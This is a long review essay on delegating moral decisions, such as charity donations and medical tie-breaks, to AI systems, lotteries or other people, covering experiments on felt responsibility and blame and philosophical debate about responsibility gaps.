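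German law may judge the draw in the same way. Under the Ethics Commission's tenth rule, accountability moves from the driver to the manufacturers and operators, and to the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. The commission compares a death caused by a self-driving car to one caused by a faulty airbag. The death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took every reasonable step to minimise the risk of injury. A company that draws lots between one pedestrian and another can meet this standard. If it draws between one and two, it knowingly accepts an average of half an extra death per crash, and it would need to show that saving the greater number was forbidden.

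The designer also lacks an excuse that drivers have. According to the commission, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court looking back at the emergency may find him blameless. The designer is not in an emergency. Kirchmair writes that people now make these choices "in cold blood", and this is equally true of a designer who chooses a lottery.

One advantage of a machine's draw over a coin toss at the roadside is that it can be checked afterwards. Bodenschatz and colleagues point out that investigators can inspect the program's code and use a tamper-resistant record to see what happened. The record would have to include the options the program evaluated, its estimates of harm, the seed and the number drawn. An investigator could then rerun the draw and determine whether there should have been one. The commission wanted an independent public agency to study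 such accidents, and by comparing records from many cars, that agency could detect a bias, such as every car steering left.

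## Handing a charity donation to an AI: experiments on delegation and felt responsibility

In the surveys about self-driving cars and hospital algorithms, people said what a machine should do in somebody else's emergency. They may see machines differently when the decision is their own and they would rather not make it. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested this with real charity donations. In two experiments, 5,639 participants could choose between two donations or hand the choice over, some to an AI and others to another participant. They delegated more often when the delegate was an AI, although earlier studies had mostly found that people object to machines making moral decisions.

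Someone who delegates a choice may feel less responsible for the result, and other people may blame her less. Whether she is less responsible is a moral question that depends on what she knew and could control, and on whether the choice was hers to hand over. Experiments can measure feelings and blame but not actual responsibility, because everyone in an experiment could be wrong about who is responsible.

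### One mosquito net or vitamin A for seven children

The options were a $5 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would buy a mosquito net for one child, and a $7 donation to Helen Keller International, which would buy vitamin A for seven children. Both reduce the risk of death for children under five, and the instructions said that GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, counts both among the best. In the basic version, the net was the default, and participants had 20 seconds to switch to vitamin A. Hüholt and Szech took the default from the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one. The choice did not affect participants' pay, and the researchers made the chosen donation for about one participant in ten.

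The donations were not a clear moral tie, since vitamin A would help more children, which is a reason to prefer it. But people disagreed about which to choose. Among those who decided for themselves, 56 per cent chose vitamin A in the basic version of the first experiment, while 65 per cent of the Americans in the second experiment chose the net. Some participants favoured nets because they last for years, or because malaria seemed deadlier. Someone who delegated may therefore have thought the donations equally good, or may not have known which was better.

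Participants who delegated would never learn which donation the researchers made. If the delegate was a person, the researchers would draw another participant at random and copy that person's choice. If it was an AI, the researchers told participants only that the AI would decide.

In the first experiment, with 800 participants who were mostly students, 17 per cent delegated to the AI and 6.75 per cent to a person. Half of all participants had a version in which they decided which of two donation vouchers to destroy, but this made no significant difference. In the second experiment, which used representative samples of 894 Germans and 3,949 Americans, 27.8 per cent delegated to the AI and 18.3 per cent to a person.

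Reluctance to burden a stranger does not explain why fewer people delegated to a human than to the AI. In a further American sample, the researchers told some participants that the stranger had already decided and would never know. Of this group, 11.6 per cent delegated, compared with 11 per cent of those given the original instructions and 18.6 per cent of those offered the AI.

Participants who found the choice hard were more likely to delegate it. In the second experiment, 16.8 per cent of those who called the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41 per cent of those who called it very difficult. They rated the difficulty afterwards, so some may have called the choice difficult to justify having avoided it.

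### Real and imaginary donations

In the second experiment, half of the participants knew that their choice was imaginary. This had opposite effects on the two kinds of delegation:

| Delegate | Imaginary donation | Real donation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Another participant | 20.7% | 15.9% |

The gap between delegation rates to the AI and to the person was about 5 percentage points when nothing was at stake and 14 when the money was real. Hüholt and Szech had expected real stakes to increase delegation, mainly to AI, and had not foreseen the fall in delegation to people. They suggest that participants may have felt that if a human was going to decide, they should do it themselves.

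Keeping the decision also took no effort in the imaginary version, because participants who kept it never had to say which donation they would make. In the real version, they had to choose. This difference might explain why delegation to the AI rose, but not why delegation to a person fell.

Participants also rated how well AI can make moral decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who could delegate to the AI, the average was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. Among those who could delegate to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people talk themselves into a higher opinion of AI when they need an excuse to hand over a decision. Because participants were randomly assigned to the versions, the groups' earlier opinions are unlikely to explain the difference.

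A less cynical explanation is that participants may have thought the AI was good at the task because the researchers appeared to trust it with real money. The effect was also small, and even the highest average was below the midpoint of the scale.

### What the AI had learned

The AI was a neural network trained on the answers of participants who made the donation decision themselves. Its inputs included how much weight people gave to cost-effectiveness and the number of people affected. It therefore imitated human choices and had no special knowledge of malaria or vitamins.

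The participants did not know this. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision. Only one of the 27 people who delegated to another participant gave that reason, while 12 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. People seem to have thought the AI had better judgement than another participant, although it had learned from the choices of similar people.

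The human delegate was closer to a lottery than the AI was. If the researchers drew from the Americans who had made a real choice, the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of the net. An AI trained on the same choices would not necessarily keep those odds. If it always gave the more likely answer and had no information distinguishing the participants, it would choose the net every time. With such information, its answers would vary, but not at random. The participants who delegated did not know the odds.

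### Feeling less responsible

Participants in the second experiment rated how much responsibility they wanted, how much they felt, and how far they had a moral obligation to decide. Those with an imaginary donation said how they would feel. The published analysis implies these averages for the three ratings combined, again on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Available delegate | Kept the decision | Delegated |
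|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 3.97 | 3.21 |
| AI | 4.13 | 3.13 |

People who delegated to a person scored 0.76 points lower than those who could have done so but decided for themselves. Among people who could delegate to an AI, the difference was one point. About two-thirds of that increase comes from the people who kept the decision, who scored higher when they could have delegated to an AI rather than a person. Those who delegated to the AI scored only 0.08 points lower than those who delegated to a person.

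Hüholt and Szech leave open whether delegating makes people feel less responsible or whether people who already feel less responsible delegate more. Their figures allow a rough check. People offered the AI delegated 9.5 percentage points more often than people offered a person. If delegating lowered someone's responsibility rating by three-quarters of a point, the average rating among everyone offered the AI should have been about 0.07 points lower than among everyone offered a person. The two averages were almost the same, at 3.85 and 3.83. This suggests that the difference between those who delegated and those who didn't has a lot to do with who chooses to delegate. The check is not conclusive, because the offer of an AI may also have made those who refused it feel more responsible.

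An older experiment avoids this problem because participants did not choose whether to share the decision. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2018), German participants divided money between themselves and a recipient. Some decided alone, and others decided with another person or a computer. In the shared decisions, the recipient got the smaller share only if both deciders selected the selfish option. Participants knew that the computer selected this option as often as people had in an earlier round.

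On a scale from 0 to 100, people who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome than people who decided alone. Those who shared it with the computer scored about 2 points lower still, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But neither kind of sharing significantly changed how guilty people expected to feel about a selfish outcome.

The computer in this experiment was close to a weighted coin, since its choices followed the known frequencies of human choices. It reduced felt responsibility about as much as a person did. But each participant could still prevent the selfish outcome on their own, which someone who hands over a decision completely cannot do.

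### When the person who delegates stands to gain

The donors in Hüholt and Szech's experiments had nothing to gain from either donation. Delegation may work differently when it helps people to take more for themselves. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide with a recipient. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35 per cent chose this, although it made the experiment take much longer, and those who did gave the recipient significantly less than the others.

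People who normally care more about others involved the AI more often, which makes selfishness a less likely explanation for involving it. In a control group, an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT under the same rules, so that the researchers could separate the effect of seeing the AI as responsible from the effect of having something between giver and recipient. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it, even though it only delivered the money and the person was still responsible for the amount.

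In a 2025 Nature paper by Nils Köbis and colleagues, people could earn more by misreporting dice rolls. They cheated more when a machine did the reporting, particularly if they only had to give it a general goal. This kind of excuse is useful to people who already know which result they want, but many of the donors who delegated may have had no preference and simply wanted to avoid choosing.

### Being blamed less

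Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied what other people think of someone who delegates. In their experiments, begun in Zurich in 2006, a first player divided 20 points among four people. He could give everyone five points, or he could keep nine, give nine to a second player and leave one for each of two receivers. He could also let the second player choose between these splits. A receiver could then give up one point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

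When the first player chose the unfair split, receivers punished him by taking an average of 4.27 points. When he delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 points from him and 3.96 from the second player. First players seem to have expected this, since 56 per cent delegated when receivers could punish them, compared with 17 per cent when nobody could. The donors in Karlsruhe faced no punishment, so they must have had other motives for delegating.

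For another group, Bartling and Fischbacher replaced the second player's choice with a computerised die that gave the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. Second players had chosen that split equally often, but the participants did not know this. When the die produced the unfair split, receivers took 2.98 points from the first player, compared with 4.64 when he chose it himself. Delegating to the die reduced the punishment by about a third, while delegating to a person had reduced it by more than two-thirds.

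If the die produced the fair split, receivers deducted only 0.56 points. They had to decide in advance how many points to deduct for each outcome, so the same people punished the same decision about five times as heavily when the die produced the unfair split. How much blame a person gets for the same act can depend on luck.

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a way to calculate each player's share of responsibility. Suppose an observer initially puts the probability of the unfair split at 30 per cent, and second players choose it 40 per cent of the time. A first player who delegates raises the probability by 10 percentage points, and a second player who then chooses the unfair split raises it by the remaining 60. The first player is therefore responsible for 10/70, or one-seventh, and the second for six-sevenths.

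If a die replaces the second player, its 60 points do not count, because chance cannot be responsible. On these numbers, the first player is then fully responsible and should be punished as much as if he had chosen the unfair split himself. Actual receivers punished him less, perhaps because some of them had expected more unfairness. If an observer had expected the unfair split half the time, delegating to the die would make that split less likely, and the first player would have no responsibility. A person's calculated responsibility therefore depends on what observers expected of people like him, so the calculation describes blame better than it describes actual responsibility.

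Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, compared delegating to a person with delegating to a machine. Each of 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a stranger's pay. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm with the same error rate in the other. The stranger could raise or lower the participant's pay by up to €4, depending on what had happened.

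After a wrong answer, strangers gave an average of €0.85 to participants who had used their own work and €1.30 to those who had relied on the machine, a statistically significant difference. In the group with human delegates, participants received €0.73 if they had used their own work and €0.83 if they had delegated, and the difference was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person.

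That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. The advantage from delegating was about €0.44 with the machine and €0.10 with a person. Judging by the published test results, a gap at least that large would occur roughly one time in five even if the kind of delegate made no difference. The puzzles also had right answers, so the strangers were judging mistakes, and they may judge how someone settles a moral tie differently. Participants delegated more often to the machine (56 per cent) than to a person (46 per cent), but the difference was not significant.

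### Preferring a lottery to a decision

People sometimes want to avoid deciding even when nobody else will lose and nobody can blame them. In *Flipping a Coin*, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014) offered students in Berlin two vouchers of equal value, one for an online shop and one for a coffee chain. The students could choose either voucher for certain, or a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of one and a 40 per cent chance of the other. Fifty-three per cent chose a lottery.

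Another of the experiments suggests that indifference between the two vouchers does not fully explain students' willingness to use a lottery. Students chose twice between a pair of vouchers together worth €24 and a single one worth €19. The first choice had a 60 per cent chance of counting and the second a 40 per cent chance. Anyone who preferred one prize should have named it both times, but 28 per cent of students named different prizes. In a separate group who chose only once, 81 per cent wanted the larger prize, whereas only 64 per cent of those who chose twice named it the second time. Many students therefore seem to have preferred one prize and still given the other a chance.

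Dwenger and colleagues explain this by "responsibility aversion". Someone who picks the coffee voucher and later wishes she had the other one can blame herself. If she had let a lottery decide, she could tell herself that it might have given her the better voucher. Their theory measures her responsibility for using the lottery by the circumstances in which another available option would have been better than every possible outcome of the lottery. With two vouchers, there are no such circumstances, because the lottery could have given her whichever one proved better.

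The same motive may affect larger decisions. German university applicants in some subjects had to submit several ranked lists of universities, any of which could determine their place. Even after the researchers excluded cases with a possible strategic reason, 14 per cent of applicants gave contradictory rankings. At least a fifth of these applicants ended up at a university they liked less than one they could have had. Although some applicants may have misunderstood the complicated rules, a survey added in the published version of *Flipping a coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2018) confirmed that the random choices were intentional.

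A student who chooses a lottery between vouchers bears the result herself, whereas the donors' choice affected children they would never meet. Dwenger and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which people making hypothetical choices for others also chose lotteries, and said they felt less responsible for the results. So a random device can probably give people some of the relief they get from an AI. But it can't give them the excuse many of the donors used, that the AI would make a better decision, because nobody believes that of a coin.

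### Being less responsible

Kirchkamp and Strobel review the conditions that philosophers and others set for holding an agent responsible. The agent's action must have caused the outcome, and the agent must have been able to choose freely and consider the consequences. Some also require that the agent be able to suffer from blame. Kirchkamp and Strobel argue that a computer meets only the first condition, so a person cannot share responsibility with it as fully as with another human. Participants in their experiment nevertheless felt no more responsible for the outcome with a computer partner than with a human one.

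Even the human delegate in the donation experiments could not take over much responsibility, because the researchers copied a choice he had already made about his own donation. He chose freely and could consider the consequences, but he did not know that his choice would settle anyone else's donation. People who delegated to him were therefore in much the same moral position as people who delegated to the AI, since in both cases only the donor knowingly decided how to settle that donation.

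A participant who let the AI choose between the charities still has to answer for that decision. She probably did nothing wrong, since the researchers had offered her the option and both charities were good. But if someone asked why she had trusted the AI, it would be a poor answer to say that it would make a better decision, because she knew nothing about how it decided. It would be better to say that she couldn't choose between two good charities, though that would justify a coin toss just as well. A doctor with a duty to use her own judgement would need a stronger reason to let an AI decide.

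People may have been more comfortable delegating because they did not know the result, but they were no less responsible. Anyone who must explain a decision needs to know what the delegate chose and why. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, reports two further experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, in which people saw an AI's decision and could then read an explanation of it. Most were very interested in the explanation, but those who wanted to protect their existing views were less likely to look at it, particularly when the AI's decision contradicted their own judgement. Some people may therefore avoid an explanation when they have most reason to question the decision.

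### An AI, a coin and a person

None of the studies described here let people hand the same moral tie to an AI, a coin or another person:

| Experiment | Who or what could take part in the decision | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Hüholt and Szech | An AI or a person | A donation to charity |
| Bartling and Fischbacher | A person or a die | A fair or unfair split of points |
| Feier and colleagues | An algorithm or a person | A stranger's pay for correct answers |
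| Kirchkamp and Strobel | A computer or a person, as joint decider | A fair or unfair split of money |
| Dwenger and colleagues | A lottery | The participant's own voucher |

The missing experiment could use a real donation that pays for the treatment of one of two children with equal claims. Each participant could name a child or delegate the choice to an AI, a coin or another participant, with the available delegate assigned at random. Each delegate would be set up to give both children an even chance. A fourth group could delegate to an AI that openly tosses a virtual coin. If more people delegated to that AI than to the ordinary coin, they would be responding to the label "AI" and not to any hope of a better decision.

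To test whether delegating itself makes people feel less responsible, the researchers should ask participants whether they want to delegate, then let a random half of those who do. The other half would have to make the choice themselves. Since the two halves would contain similar people, a difference in their responsibility ratings would be an effect of delegating. The researchers would also tell only some participants which child got the treatment, because a donor may feel relieved only while she doesn't know.

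Observers would read what each participant had done and decide whether to reduce that participant's pay. In a second version, one child would clearly benefit more than the other. An even draw would be harder to defend in that case, and the researchers could see whether observers blame people more for delegating when there is no tie.

If a fifth of participants delegated to one device and a quarter to another, the researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would require about 4,400 participants, slightly fewer than in Hüholt and Szech's second experiment. About 220 people in a group would ask to delegate, and 110 of them would have their request granted. If ratings vary by about one point from person to person, those numbers would be enough to detect a fall of 0.4 points in felt responsibility, roughly half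 the difference that Hüholt and Szech found between people who delegated to a person and people who decided for themselves.

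## The doctor who hands over a tragic choice: is it good to be relieved of responsibility?

People who let an AI decide on a charity donation felt less responsible than those who chose for themselves. People who feel no responsibility may take less care, but John Danaher, a philosopher in the law school at Galway in Ireland, argues that this relief can sometimes be a good reason to use a machine.

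Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes a doctor who has the time and resources to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Normally she would have a duty to save both, so whichever patient she treats, she may feel that she has failed the other. Danaher thinks the doctor might do better to let a machine choose, and that the rest of us should then sometimes accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

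### The gap that most philosophers want to close

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, we can usually blame its designer, owner or operator, because they control how it works. Matthias was concerned with machines that change their own rules as they learn during use. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) reduces his argument to two premises. People often cannot predict or control what such a machine will do, and they are responsible for what it does only if they can. So when the machine does harm, no person is responsible, and neither is the machine, because it cannot be. Matthias thought we must either accept this or do without such machines.

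According to Danaher, a European Commission report on self-driving cars listed five kinds of responsibility, and several can be missing at once. After a death, there may be nobody to account for it in public, nobody to blame or nobody to pay compensation. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent the harm, or nobody who tries to become the kind of person who takes responsibility for it. One kind can be present without the others, as when a hospital's insurer compensates a family although nobody did anything wrong.

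*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* (Friedman 2024) divides the responses into three groups. Some philosophers doubt that the gap exists, some accept it without much concern, and some worry about it and disagree about whether anyone can fill it. The usual way to fill it is to trace the machine's behaviour back to people. We hold a manager responsible for the staff she supervises and an owner for a dog he has trained, even though neither controls every movement. A hospital might be responsible for its software in the same way.

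Daniel Tigard belongs to the first group. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that the supposed gap rests on a confusion. As Danaher reports the argument, if we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fit object of blame, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. *Find the Gap* (2024) partly agrees, on the grounds that people's knowledge and control are often incomplete even when no machine is involved, and we still hold one another responsible.

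*Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) criticises Tigard's practical suggestions of taking measures against the people behind the machine or correcting its future behaviour. Correcting a faulty network does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products. Kiener, by contrast, goes further than Tigard and argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2025) that AI creates an abundance of responsible people instead of a responsibility gap.

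Tigard's argument works well for blame in the case of Hill and Shaw, the two patients with equal claims to one course of a drug. If the doctor drew lots fairly between them, nobody is to blame for Shaw's death, and nobody needs to be. The argument works less well for explanation, because if an opaque machine made the choice, there may be nobody who can tell Shaw's sister why he went without the drug.

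### What remains after a justified choice

Danaher's argument begins with the idea of a moral remainder, the regret or duty to make amends that is left after a justified choice has harmed someone. He takes the idea from the philosophers Bernard Williams and Lisa Tessman. He calls a choice tragic if two obligations or values conflict so that the person must sacrifice one of them, and no reasoning can remove the loss.

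There are two ways to deny that the doctor faces such a choice. The first is to argue that people can only have a duty to do what is possible. The doctor cannot save both patients, so she has no duty to save both, and there is no conflict. The second is to argue that if the 50-year-old would gain more years of healthy life, the duty to save that patient outweighs the duty to save the other.

Williams's reply compares conflicts of belief, conflicts of desire and moral conflicts. In Danaher's version, a man believes he married on a Friday, but looks up the date, finds it was a Saturday and no longer holds his old belief. If he wants both a holiday in Aruba and a summer fellowship in New York, and chooses Aruba, he still wants to have gone to New York and may regret his choice while on holiday. Williams thinks moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire, so the doctor's obligation to the patient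 she did not save will stay with her too.

Tessman gives two reasons why such conflicts are common. People value many things, such as freedom and security, that no single scale can measure. Each person is also unique, so a doctor cannot make up for failing one patient by saving another. Only the second reason applies to Hill and Shaw, because both stand to gain the same thing from the same drug.

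Regret is weak evidence of an unmet obligation, because a conscientious doctor may feel guilty about a patient whom nobody could have saved. But Shaw's claim to the drug was as strong as Hill's, and it remains unmet whatever the doctor feels. The remainder therefore includes both her distress and what the hospital still owes Shaw and his family, such as honesty and the best care it can give him without the drug. Letting a machine choose might spare the doctor that distress, but the hospital would still have to meet those obligations.

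### Why a machine might be a cheaper delegate

Danaher's argument then runs as follows:

1. Some choices leave a moral remainder whatever the person does.
2. People cope by denying the conflict, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making it themselves and living with it.
3. Each of these has benefits and costs, and none is always best.
4. Handing the choice to another person moves the burden to that person. A machine feels no distress, so handing it the choice costs less.
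5. People lose this advantage if others trace the machine's choice back to them and blame them for it.
6. So it is sometimes good to let a machine make a tragic choice and leave the responsibility gap open.

He calls the three ways of coping illusionism, delegation and responsibilisation:

| What the doctor does | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Denies the conflict | She feels better and can keep working | She ignores the truth, and the illusion may break |
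| Hands over the choice | Someone better placed may bear the burden | That person may suffer, and her own judgement may weaken |
| Chooses and lives with it | She faces the truth and exercises her judgement | She may suffer, and others may blame her unfairly |

It is often sensible to delegate a decision to another person. Two farmers who agree to divide a field fairly, but disagree about what is fair, can go to an arbitrator. Danaher, following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, thinks the arbitrator helps them only by deciding for them. If he told them to divide the field fairly, he would return the problem to them.

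Leaving responsibility with a person can also do harm. Danaher cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the user of an automated system takes the blame for a failure that the user could hardly have prevented. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, reviewing his paper for Jotwell in 2022, recalls a similar argument for leaving steering wheels out of fully self-driving cars. A person with a wheel might blame herself for a fatal crash that no human could have reacted fast enough to avoid.

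Danaher's main evidence for the fourth step is the distress of Facebook's content moderators, who remove traumatic material so that users don't have to see it. Crootof adds drone operators and people who review police video. But moderators suffer largely because of what they have to watch. A machine could spare them that even if a person at the company remained fully responsible for every decision. So the example shows that machines can take over distressing work, but it doesn't show that a responsibility gap is good.

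A hospital triage team is a closer parallel, because its members may suffer from having to choose. Danaher thinks the relief comes mainly from changing in advance what we expect of people. If everyone accepts that the doctor did not have to make this choice herself, they will have less reason to blame her afterwards.

Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices where people have good grounds to trust the system and to think that it takes account of the conflicting values. He also assumes that machines do not suffer, which he considers a safe assumption for the systems of 2022. If a future machine found such choices distressing, handing them over would again move the burden to someone else.

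### The same relief from a coin

A coin does not suffer either, and Danaher himself mentions tossing one when two patients seem equal in every respect. The first of the four criticisms he answers is that a lottery makes sophisticated machines unnecessary. His example is three sailors on a raft that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. They can draw lots without judging whose life is worth most, and no sailor has to choose the victim.

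Danaher replies that machines can help run large lotteries, which people find hard to manage. He also thinks that people often want a delegate to weigh reasons, especially when the options are not finely balanced or there are too many considerations for a person to handle. A health service dividing its budget among hospitals and technologies might want an AI to find patterns in the data, and would hardly want to allocate the whole budget by lottery.

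The first reply doesn't support using an AI to pick between Hill and Shaw. A computer may run the draw, but a coin would do as well for two patients. The second reply changes the case. If the AI finds a good reason to prefer Hill, there was no tie. The doctor would then have something to tell Shaw's sister, and there would be less reason to welcome a responsibility gap. If the AI finds no reason, its pick has no advantage over a coin toss, and the odds are less certain.

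An AI could add more when the options differ but nobody can rank them, as with many budgets. But whoever designed or trained it has influenced how it weighs one value against another. A health service may feel relieved that it did not choose between cancer care and mental health, although the software's settings in effect determined the choice. It would be better to decide openly and in advance what the system should favour.

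Lang and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, a hospital that has already decided to allocate a drug by weighted lottery lets a computer carry out the draw, so the computer takes over only the randomizing. In the second, which is their main example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI that is usually more accurate classifies it as benign. The radiologist has to decide how far to trust the AI over her own judgement. A doctor who asks an AI to weigh up Hill and Shaw is in a similar position to the radiologist, because she has to decide whether its answer is a discovery or just a pick.

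This can make the AI less of a relief to the doctor than a fair coin, because she can suspect the AI of misreading the files. If it picks Hill, she may later notice something that favoured Shaw and wonder whether she should have overruled the AI.

### Relief that depends on apparent reasons

Danaher also answers the criticism that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. His example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The dispute that followed showed that several reasonable standards of fairness cannot all be met at once. A programmer has to write the compromise among them into the code, whereas a judge can leave it vague, so the person responsible can no longer pretend that the decision satisfies everyone.

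Danaher accepts that software can have this effect, but says designers can avoid it by building a system that combines many considerations without revealing how it weighs them, much as human judgement often does. He argues that such opacity may be an advantage in a tragic choice because it makes delegation less painful. He admits that choosing among the three ways of coping is itself a kind of tragic choice, since a doctor who delegates gives up the benefits of deciding for herself.

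This is the least convincing of his replies. He objects to illusionism because it hides the truth and may collapse, but an opaque AI can produce the same illusion. Suppose it returns "Hill" along with a paragraph about his prospects, when the hospital's criteria leave the two men tied. The doctor may come to believe there was a reason to prefer Hill. Her relief then depends on thinking she did not face a tragic choice, so she has denied the conflict as well as delegated it.

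Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that an AI's output can look more objective than it is because the person who sees it is far from the human decisions behind it. People choose the training data, decide how to label it and settle which errors matter most. A coin toss does not create this illusion, because nobody thinks that heads is evidence about a patient.

Still, people may find the result easier to accept if it appears to be based on reasons. Keren and Teigen's participants disliked tossing a coin for a patient's life even when many of them approved of equal chances. Shaw's sister might find it less insulting to hear that an advanced system had considered his case. Families' peace of mind matters, and the doctor may be tempted to say no more.

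But the sister's acceptance would rest on a mistake if the system had found no relevant difference. The doctor could test for this by asking whether she would still accept the result if she knew how the system had picked. If she later learned from a log that the system had responded to Shaw's postcode, her trust would probably turn to anger, and the doctor's relief would not last either. An honest explanation that the men were tied and the hospital drew lots may be harder for her to hear, but it leaves nothing for her to discover later.

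An AI could be similarly honest by reporting that the files contain no relevant difference and calling a separate random number generator to make the pick. Any comfort from its careful reading would then be justified, because it would be comfort about the search for a difference, not about the pick.

### Answering for the choice of procedure

The most direct objection to Danaher is that the doctor remains responsible because she chose to delegate. Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegation never reduces a person's responsibility for the outcome. Danaher adapts one of his examples, in which hospital managers let a machine divide resources among treatments and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided the resources themselves, so Di Nucci sees no reason why using the machine should excuse them. Lang and colleagues illustrate his view with a hospital that runs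 a weighted lottery on a computer. On this view, the hospital is as responsible for the result as if its staff had thrown darts at a board with areas sized to match the weights.

Danaher gives three replies. First, deciding to delegate is different from making the tragic choice. The farmers can be right to go to an arbitrator even if his decision is controversial. Second, people who understand how hard these choices are should be slow to blame someone for delegating. Third, it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, even when nobody has delegated it.

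The farmers' arbitrator is a poor model for an opaque machine, because he is a responsible person who can explain his decision and answer for it. The third reply is stronger but undermines the case for the machine. If nobody deserves blame for the outcome of a true tie, a doctor who chooses Hill herself, without an improper motive, does not deserve blame for Shaw's death, so handing the choice to a machine cannot relieve her of any. At most, it may persuade other people not to blame her, which is what Danaher hopes machines will do. A hospital could also persuade them by explaining what a tie is.

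The doctor must still check the tie and the procedure, and make sure that someone can explain both to the families. *Cared for But Not Cared About?* (2026), on AI in nursing, makes a related distinction. Many people and systems may contribute to what happens to a patient, but identifiable people must still explain and justify it.

Danaher's remaining criticism concerns people who abuse this kind of relief. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe "agency laundering", in which someone uses a technology to obscure their own responsibility and stop others from demanding an account. Their examples include Facebook, which blamed the complexity of its advertising system after the system offered antisemitic categories to advertisers, although Facebook controlled the system and profited from it.

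Danaher replies that if nobody ought to bear responsibility for a tragic choice, nothing of value is lost when someone avoids it. He accepts that dishonest people may call an ordinary choice tragic, so he says institutions should discuss openly, before they delegate, whether the choice really is tragic and whether the benefits are worth the loss of human judgement. If the system causes serious and unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without making one person pay. These are good safeguards, but they also narrow the responsibility gap, because somebody has to run the discussion, record its result and defend it later.

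Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) agree with Danaher that some responsibility gaps are welcome, but for a different reason. They imagine a government that can have either officials or an AI decide who qualifies for financial aid, with the same number of mistakes either way. If officials decided, some mistakes would be wrongs for which an official was responsible, and being responsible for a wrong is bad for that person. Using the AI would spare officials this, even if none of them would have felt guilty.

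To show that wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer, Munch and colleagues describe a parent whose daughter, Anna, has been in a fight with Dora. One girl attacked and the other defended herself, but nobody will ever find out who the attacker was. The parent still has reason to hope, for Anna's sake, that it was not her. Munch and colleagues do not claim that this kind of reason always outweighs others. They also accept that a government that chooses the AI is probably at least partly responsible for what the AI does.

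Their reason is weak in an exact tie. The doctor does not wrong Shaw merely by giving the drug to Hill, so there is no wrongdoing to spare her from. The doctor might wrong Shaw if she chose Hill out of dislike for Shaw. A lottery would protect them both from that, but so would many other procedures that keep the doctor's feelings out of the choice.

Lang and colleagues also use Danaher's terms, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their example, the radiologist defers to an AI that misses a cancer, and the patient dies of it. They think the radiologist is not to blame, but that this leaves a responsibility gap somebody ought to fill. In their view, the hospital and its staff should voluntarily take responsibility for explaining the system's recommendations and answering for past harm, and the developers for anticipating errors and preventing repeats. All of them knew an opaque system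 would leave such gaps and chose to use it anyway.

If responsibility is divided, no single doctor has to carry all of it. But promising to explain an opaque pick does not enable a hospital to explain it, so Hill and Shaw think the hospital would do better to use a draw. The sister then has the full explanation once she knows the rule and the result. Crootof admired Danaher's paper but expected to keep arguing for closing responsibility gaps.

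### Decisions that need a person

In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) offers a way to divide the work between people and machines by distinguishing original decisions from derivative ones. The body that writes the rules of a sport makes original decisions, and a referee who applies those rules makes derivative ones. The line is often blurred, but responsibility for a derivative decision usually lies with the people who made the original one.

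Her example is a nurse who sorts emergency patients by the hospital's guidelines. A woman in her early twenties comes in with chest pain. The guidelines treat her as low-risk because of her age and sex, so the nurse puts her far down the queue, and she has a heart attack while she waits. If the guidelines overlooked patients like her, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse who followed them correctly. If the guidelines were as good as possible, perhaps nobody is responsible, because no queue can put every urgent patient first.

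Alrawashdeh argues that only moral agents, who can understand moral reasons and properly be blamed or thanked, should make original decisions. She thinks computers cannot understand why killing or torture is wrong unless they are conscious and can feel pain. If a person harms someone, the victim can say "you have wronged me" and may find it easier to recover, but there is no point in saying this to a computer. She therefore accepts that machines may make derivative decisions, as long as some person is willing to answer for them.

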